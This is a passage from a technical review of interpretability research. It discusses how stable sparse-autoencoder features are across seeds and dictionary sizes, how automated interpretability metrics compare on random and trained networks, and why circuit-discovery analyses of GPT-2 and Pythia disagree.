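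The limit on how many latents can be active at once can greatly affect how many are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at once and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. It also reports that analysts can predict from a single run which latents are stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, a predictor based on six statistics would rank the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a predictor using only how often each latent was active.

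Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of the unstable latents and 32% of the stable ones.

To compare the effects of stable and unstable latents, the researchers removed some latents from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. They also inserted the reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents. Even then, removing unstable latents did little harm, and much less than removing stable ones.

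So different seeds agree best on the latents that contribute most, on average, to GPT-2's predictions. But a latent that is active on one token in ten thousand could be crucial on those tokens and hardly affect the average, which is a concern for anyone looking for a rare behaviour.

### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

A latent may fail to reappear because the second SAE doesn't cover that part of activation space, or because it describes the same part with different axes. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of perpendicular directions of length one and covers the whole region. But the similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is never above 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

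Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 96 SAEs. They measured effective rank, a rough count of how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents in another almost as well as for those in the original SAE. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE also worked about equally well on others.

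This is decent evidence that the unstable latents are not just noise. However, 59 to 65% of 768 is about 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of an arbitrary vector's squared length on average. Some overlap between runs is therefore inevitable, so the comparison within and between SAEs is more convincing than the overlap itself. A subspace with hundreds of dimensions is also much coarser than the plane in which a model represents the days of the week. If only what rival decompositions share is objective, then the subspace these SAEs share is objective, but we can infer little from it about which features it contains.

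The researchers also tested whether shared subspaces can cause instability. They made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 features that all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80 ordinary features. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane containing those features.

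The test supports the proposed mechanism, though Gerasimov and colleagues accept that it does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The SAEs disagreed even though the 20 planted features had definite directions, so they had failed to find the right axes. A further analysis partly recovered the planted directions by grouping inputs on which only one unstable latent was active. In a real model, disagreement within a subspace could therefore mean either that no axes are special, as with the circle of weekdays, or that the SAE cannot find the special axes.

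### Changing the dictionary size

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, eight on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. On GPT-2, the mean squared error in reconstructing activations fell from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest. The extra latents might have reduced the error by representing something the smaller SAEs had missed or by dividing what they already represented into finer parts.

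Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Suppose an activation vector extends 2 units in some direction. If the small SAE has no latent for that direction, the squared error is 4, and adding a latent that supplies the 2 units reduces it to 0. If the small SAE already supplies the 2 units, adding the latent makes the total 4 and raises the squared error from 0 to 4. They call a latent *novel* if adding it lowers the error, and a *reconstruction latent* if it overlaps with latents already in the small SAE and so has to replace them instead of being added alongside them.

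Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by similarity. They classified a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 for GPT-2, or 0.4 for Gemma, with every latent in the smaller SAE. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, and for GPT-2 they showed that latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

In the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match in the smallest SAE. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

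To replace reconstruction latents, the researchers linked each latent in one SAE to every latent in the other whose similarity to it was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. They turned the SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 in stages, by adding novel latents and swapping the rest. Both the additions and the swaps reduced the error on average.

This is strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The number of novel latents is less certain because it depends on the similarity threshold. A latent halfway between two perpendicular directions barely qualifies as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three equally has a similarity of only about 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even though it may add no new information. Testing the reconstruction error directly would reveal the mistake.

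### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" is to "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty can favour such combinations, so Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to take them apart. They trained it on the decoder directions of the first SAE instead of on the network's activations.

The meta-SAE reconstructed each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents, accounting for 55% of the variance. Much of the decomposition was easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system divided into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

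To check that such readings were informative, the researchers gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. The latents of a large SAE therefore seem to be partly combinations of the latents of a small one.

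The decomposition is only partial, since the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose dictionary size and sparsity limit the analysts chose, so another meta-SAE might divide the Einstein latent differently. The decomposition shows that the latent is not atomic by one reasonable standard, which is enough to undermine the claim that these SAEs find canonical units. It does not show that GPT-2 detects that a text is about Einstein by combining science, Germany and fame. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

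### Splitting and absorption

The best-known effect of enlarging a dictionary is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting alone is only weak evidence against objective features, because a digit in base64 text is still part of base64 text.

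Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes what a latent responds to depend on what else is in the dictionary, even when the network and the analyst's question stay the same. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a dictionary with one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. Both apply to a text about algebra, but the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by activating only the algebra latent, whose direction then includes the general mathematical part. Similarly, a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent.

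An analyst who reads only the texts that activate a latent will not notice similar texts that fail to activate it. To test for such failures, Tian and colleagues gave a language model fifteen texts that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In an SAE with a million latents, they found 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 20% or less. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate them.

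Poor sensitivity is a defect, but it affected only 6% of the most interpretable latents in that SAE. The true share could be higher or lower, because the method excludes latents that are rarely active or need a long context, and these made up nearly four-fifths of latents in SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in each of seven types of SAE, so although larger dictionaries represent more, a given latent is less likely to cover everything its label suggests.

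Absorption probably isn't the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption, but in their experiments it made features more similar across seeds.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often argue that a latent is a real feature by showing that they can explain it. Usually, one language model writes an explanation based on texts where the latent is active, and another uses that explanation to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

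Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative a high automated interpretability score is. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In some copies they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. They also included the models as they were before training. As a further control, they fed the trained models a new random vector every time a token occurred, so repeats of the same token had different vectors.

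They scored 100 latents from each SAE. The control scored close to chance, but the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones in many cases, especially among the larger models. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too.

The random networks' apparent features may come from the text. If an input is the sum of a few concept directions, say 2u + v, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 2Wu + Wv, which is still the sum of a few directions. An SAE could find those directions, which would correspond to something in the input even though the network had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks preserve such structure and may add to it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

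They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they remained tied to one or a few tokens. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers. Other researchers found that SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

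If latents from a random network pass a test almost as often as latents from a trained one, passing is weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned. Suppose 70% of the trained network's latents pass and 60% of the random network's do, and treat these as the pass rates for learned and unlearned latents. If we initially gave a latent a 50% chance of reflecting something learned, seeing it pass should raise that to only about 54%. But the random network's pass rate gives us no reason to go below 50%. Heap and colleagues likewise say that SAEs on trained models may well find meaningful features, but that the scores are not enough to establish this.

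Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. Training therefore seems to give the activations a structure that leads different SAEs to the same directions. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that SAEs faithfully recover the features a random network inherits from its input text, though the two studies used different models.

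### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.
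- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test. With about 160 latents active at once, it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary version of the same SAE. In another type of SAE, its interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90. Its causal editing score was 0.73, against 0.72. The causal editing test measures whether replacing some latents' values can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

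The word "random" is a little misleading for this version, because a similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn about 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can turn to within 53 degrees of it, which is a similarity of 0.6. With tens of thousands of latents that can all move this far, the SAE can still learn a lot. The result may be better evidence that an SAE needs to adjust its starting directions only a little than that random directions work well.

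The fully frozen versions, a stricter control, did noticeably worse. They explained only 58 to 60% of the variance, and at similar sparsity they scored roughly 0.6 for causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. But in one probing test, which looks for the single latent that best detects a concept such as positive sentiment, the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some latents will track a concept by chance.

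An analyst who searches 73,728 latents and finds one that detects sentiment fairly well has learned little about whether the network has a unit for sentiment. Evidence from reconstruction and causal editing is more informative, because complete randomness does lower those scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

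### Giving more weight to the most active latents

An average score can also mislead because it gives every latent equal weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents from them. It ranked latents by dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

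They then tested whether an explanation captured how strongly a latent responds. A language model read the explanation and ranked three texts with low, medium and high activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. The overall gap is small, and it varied by type of SAE. Dominant latents scored about five percentage points lower in TopK SAEs but slightly higher in JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. The direction of the overall gap is interesting because one would hope that the most dominant latents would be the clearest.

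The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs are hard to count as either one feature or two. One SAE on Pythia 160M had a latent for the definite article and another for possessives such as "his" and "whose". Their encoder vectors had a similarity of only 0.21, and in the test data the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their decoder directions, however, had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations on a set of test prompts made the model more likely to choose the word "aim", by similar amounts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

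These two latents activate on different inputs but have nearly the same effects. An analyst who wants to know what the model detects could therefore count two units, while another who wants to steer it could count one, and neither would be mistaken. This is the kind of interest-relativity Cummins described, and it would remain even if every seed produced the same pair.

### Designs that make runs agree

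Researchers have proposed several ways to make SAEs more stable. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Fel and colleagues tie each latent's direction to typical examples in the data. Another group trains the latents in a fixed order, so that the first few must reconstruct the input as well as they can before the rest add detail. A third trains SAEs on text the model generated, because outside text may contain material unlike the model's training data. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training.

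Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were more stable. Like averaging repeated measurements, the method avoids relying on any single run. However, it requires several training runs, and because it favours latents that the runs have in common, it would tend to drop a rare one like the latent for Supreme Court citations. Some latents drifted towards less stable directions during the further training, which suggests that those directions were useful for reconstruction.

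Agreement on individual latents may not be necessary for some purposes. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between the matched latents of SAEs with different seeds. But its measure of the localisation of causal effects remained stable across separately trained networks.

A more stable SAE design is not necessarily more accurate, because its constraints alone can make separate runs agree. An SAE with the same frozen random decoder in every run, for example, would have identical directions on any network. Researchers could check for this by also applying each new design to a random network. If its latents were just as stable there, their stability would come from the constraints rather than from anything the network had learned.

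## Circuits found in the same language model by different analyses

Circuits, like causal-role functions in biology, depend on which behaviour someone wants to explain. But two analysts who study the same behaviour in the same model may find different circuits. Mahale (2026) reports in *Explanation Multiplicity* that Lan and colleagues describe a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour, and a third judged both to be partly correct. A single case like this is hard to learn much from, because the teams may have made many choices differently. Researchers can learn more by deliberately varying those choices while keeping the model and the behaviour the same.

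### The indirect-object task

A reader of "When Alice and Ben went to the library, Ben gave a book to" will expect the next word to be "Alice", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues introduced this task, called indirect object identification, in 2022, and it has become the most common test for circuit-finding methods. Researchers usually count a model as right if it gives "Alice" a higher probability than "Ben", so guessing would be right half the time.

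Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. They found that a small part of the network produced most of the behavior they were studying, and that ablating much of the rest had little effect. This part included name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. They also found backup name-mover heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when researchers ablate the main ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation for other heads and for whole layers, and called it the hydra effect.

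Whether the backup heads belong to the circuit depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst can leave them out when explaining how the undamaged model picks "Alice", but has to include them when trying to stop the model from picking "Alice".

### How the ablation changes the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablated the rest of the network. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation.

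For example, suppose a head outside the circuit outputs 10 plus 1 if the answer is the first name in the sentence, and 10 minus 1 if it is the second. An analyst could replace this output in three ways.

- Zero removes both the information about the name and the constant 10, which later parts of the network may need in order to work at all.
- The average, 10, removes only the information.
- The value from a sentence with the opposite answer supplies the wrong information, which the circuit then has to outweigh.

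A circuit could therefore pass with the average and fail with the other two. Two analysts may report different scores for it without disagreeing about the network, because they tested the circuit under different conditions. But if each uses a score to decide which edges to keep, they may end up with different circuits.

### Seven choices in one analysis

Mahale's study, a single-author preprint from August 2026, tested how much such choices matter in combination. Its motivation was legal. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same software would file compatible accounts. He used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices:

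- how to estimate each edge's importance,
- how to ablate,
- how to alter the prompts that supply replacement activations,
- how to measure performance,
- how strict a threshold to use for the circuit's size,
- which version of the prompts to use, and
- which random seed to use, which here determines the sample of prompts.

He took every option from published software and registered his plan before running the main analysis. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven ways of estimating importance crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

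A program then converted each circuit into a statement about where in the network it was concentrated and how large it was. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. The analyses did not meet even the loosest standard Mahale had set in advance, which required 80% of them to produce the same statement.

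The circuits themselves had little in common, with the median pair sharing only 4% of the edges found in either circuit. This is more than chance, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and two random circuits of 200 edges would share about 0.3%. But overlap also depends on whether the analyst counts edges or components. A random circuit of 1,000 edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so two such circuits would contain the same components but share less than 2% of their edges.

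Standardising the measure of performance reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Standardising the seed made almost no difference. The disagreement therefore came from decisions that an analyst could defend, unlike the disagreement between SAEs that differ only in their random initialisation.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so many pairs compared a tiny part of the network with a large one. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement. This must be the one pointing to the early layers, because no other statement occurred that often, so these circuits account for most of the 3,107 analyses that led to it. Random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement. For these large circuits, "early layers" may reflect little more than their including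 part of nearly everything in the network.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits. The 27% is mostly an average of two very different groups. The statements never differed among circuits with 10,000 edges, but among circuits with 10 edges they differed for 45% of pairs, against 73% for random circuits. The small circuits are the better evidence, and they show that the methods do better than chance but often locate the behaviour in different places.

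Mahale also tested whether the circuits behaved alike when he ran them on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right or wrong about 60% of the time. To judge such a figure, one has to allow for agreement by luck. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

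κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The kappa statistic is 0 for unrelated circuits and 1 for circuits that always agree. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and he concluded that they were not interchangeable.

This conclusion is too strong for many of the circuits. The smallest ones were right on only 51% of prompts, which is close to guessing, so they disagree with other circuits because they cannot do the task, rather than because they do it differently. More than half of the circuits had qualified on comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much the behaviour suffers when researchers remove the circuit. A circuit can score well on this without being able to produce the behaviour alone. The largest circuits were right on 95% of prompts, so their low kappa shows only that they made their few errors on different prompts.

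### Different edges with the same effects

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about function. It used the simpler task of continuing a repeated sequence, with other words between the two occurrences. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands and a mixture, matched the words for length, and drew three fresh samples for each of these five sets. They then applied ACDC to five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

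The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. An analyst who saw only the diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The researchers checked this in several ways.

- They tested each circuit on words from the other bands, and found that the edges specific to one band were also useful for the others.
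- They kept only a core of edges that most bands shared. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- They exchanged internal activations between runs on words from different bands, and found them interchangeable.

Circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the search within one band. The study suggests that ACDC samples from a set of circuits that work equally well.

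The way ACDC removes edges makes it plausible that different samples of words would produce different circuits. Suppose that two edges, x and y, carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC tests x first and removes it if the output changes by less than 0.001. With one sample of words the change is 0.0009, so ACDC removes x and has to keep y. With another sample the change is 0.0011, so ACDC keeps x and can then remove y. A difference of 0.0002 in one measurement therefore determines which edge is in the circuit.

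The study also found that a common way of testing circuits conceals such differences. If a circuit includes one edge leading out of a head, researchers often leave all of that head's outgoing edges intact during the test. The test then includes edges that are not in the circuit, which raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected showed which ones mattered.

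A failure to find different mechanisms could mean only that the tests are insensitive, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the usual procedure then detected the difference in both structure and function. This is a useful control, although copying and memory are probably easier to tell apart than two ways of copying. The researchers note that their transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. They also did not look for specialisation within a component. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern.

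### Degeneracy and spandrels

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares its results to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function. For example, in the genetic code, several triplets of DNA letters can stand for the same amino acid. If the comparison holds, there may be no single real circuit among the 75, just as there is no single real triplet for such an amino acid. All 75 circuits can be correct if the claim is only that each is sufficient.

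The study also compares the edges specific to one band to spandrels, because these edges look like adaptations to rare or common words but are by-products of the search. Gould and Lewontin took the term from architecture, where it means the spaces left between the arches that support a dome, and used it for traits that arise as by-products rather than adaptations.

The boundary of each circuit, however, depends on the method in a way that the boundary of a spandrel does not. A spandrel is a by-product of how the builders made the church, and it is there whether or not anyone draws a plan. The edges are in the network too, but ACDC, rather than training, assigned them to one frequency band when it kept them for one sample of words and removed them for another.

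The shared core is a better candidate for an objective unit, because it remained when the words and the samples changed. But the researchers found it with one algorithm and one threshold for each model, so they have not shown that another method would find it.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found multiple circuits in GPT-2 that perform the indirect-object task. They tested each circuit with every other edge in the model set to zero, and called a circuit that still performed the task a sheaf. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

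Chen and colleagues found two circuits in the same language model, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both got every prompt right. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two combined, while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. When the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of those edges.

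Chen and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, these circuits all support the task during normal operation.

Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the circuit with 1,158 edges and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the other circuit works only when most of the network is removed. In the second case, the network could use the other circuit but normally would not. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal ruined performance, so it may have favoured pairs in which removing one circuit ruins performance even when most of the other remains.

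GPT-2 small also has nearly six trillion sets of three edges, and the test requires only a choice between two names, so it may not be very surprising that a few sets pass. The result still shows that being small and perfectly accurate is not enough to single out one circuit.

### Why the studies disagree about function

Mahale found that circuits with different edges behaved differently, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that such circuits behaved alike. But the two studies differed in nearly every respect.

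| | Mahale | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Task | Choosing between two names | Copying a repeated sequence |
| Discovery method | Estimating each edge's importance from gradients | Removing edges one at a time with ACDC |
| What varied | Seven choices in the analysis | Word frequency and the sample |
| Test of function | Whether circuits get the same prompts right | Transfer to other words, a shared core and exchanged activations |

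The discovery method may be the most important difference. Gradient-based methods can rank each edge separately and keep the highest-ranked ones, which may not connect into a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one such method recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in its larger models, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99% with circuits of the same size. Mahale used gradient-based methods, so his circuits may have failed to match largely because many of them did not work, whereas ACDC's circuits worked and so could match.

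The tasks may also differ in how many mechanisms they involve. Copying a sequence is the same operation whatever the words are. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual indirect-object prompts form families that depend on the prompt's wording, and that the same name-mover head can carry different signals in different families. If so, analysts who use different prompts for the indirect-object task may be finding different mechanisms.

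An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models both tasks and applying both kinds of discovery method to each. The researchers would keep only circuits that can do the task alone, say with 95% accuracy, and compare circuits of similar size. They would then test whether a shared core is enough for each task and whether swapping activations between circuits changes the answers. They would also need to measure how often a single circuit gives different answers to the same prompt when the replacement activations change, so that they could interpret disagreement between circuits on individual prompts. A network with two known mechanisms would serve as a control.

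If the working circuits were interchangeable on both tasks, Mahale's result would mostly reflect circuits that did not work. If they were interchangeable for copying but not for indirect objects, the difference between the tasks would be the likely explanation. If the result depended on the discovery method even among working circuits, analysts would have the more serious problem of justifying their trust in one method over another. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia 160M, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also used, but the replication keeps the indirect-object task and his own discovery methods, so it would not settle which explanation is right.

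### Neurons as ready-made units

Analysts could avoid some of these choices by building circuits from individual neurons. They have to search for latents, but the nonlinear function in an MLP block already defines the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and they use neurons to trace circuits.

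Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an informal essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. He had helped to popularise the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, but he now thinks that everyone misread the main examples. The best known is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata noticed that cats' faces and the fronts of cars both contain a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. "V shape" therefore describes the neuron better than "cats and cars", which would not have predicted these other cases.

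A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative signs, or poles, separately. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a passage quoted in a review by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, the auditor writes that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". On this view, a neuron often seems to have several meanings because nobody has found a good description of it yet.

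How many functions a neuron has depends on what counts as one function. One of Cammarata's neurons responded to "iy", came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats this as one neuron that grew related branches. His view resembles the proposal that a biological trait is whatever shares an evolutionary history. Both have the same difficulty, because the history does not determine when a branch has changed enough to count as separate. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

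The standard for counting a neuron as interpretable can greatly affect the figures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but he now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 have one main meaning. The network has not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

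Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely, though one of its examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model active for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

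Even if most neurons have a clear meaning, analysts still have to decide which of a great many neurons make up the mechanism for a given answer. Nanda raised the related concern that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something different in combination with others.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

In one of Cammarata's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Removing a group of 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba", the hero, and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. In the November preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) accepts that this shows the group matters but asks how much of it is necessary and whether other neurons could do the same. He tested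 groups of 12 neurons in smaller models rather than those 18, because a group of 12 has only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets and he could test every one.

One analysis tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions. By the usual standards, the analysis had found a group of neurons for answering questions about capitals.

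But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model needed these neurons to be on, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried any information about Paris or Stockholm. This is a real case of the problem that Miller and colleagues described, because zeroing and swapping test different things. An analyst who used only zeroing would have included these neurons in the mechanism, even though they have nothing specific to do with the answer.

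Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify the main character as Simba. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the longer question, which made the model prefer "Simba". The same procedure changed the preferred answer for most questions in three models, while copying the activations of random neurons never changed it.

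Changing the answer usually required only part of the group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. For many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions whose answer the full group changed | Of these, questions with two disjoint subsets that each changed it |
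|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These counts depend on the scores the model gave to the two answers. Yavuz did not check the disjoint subsets by having the model write out its answer.

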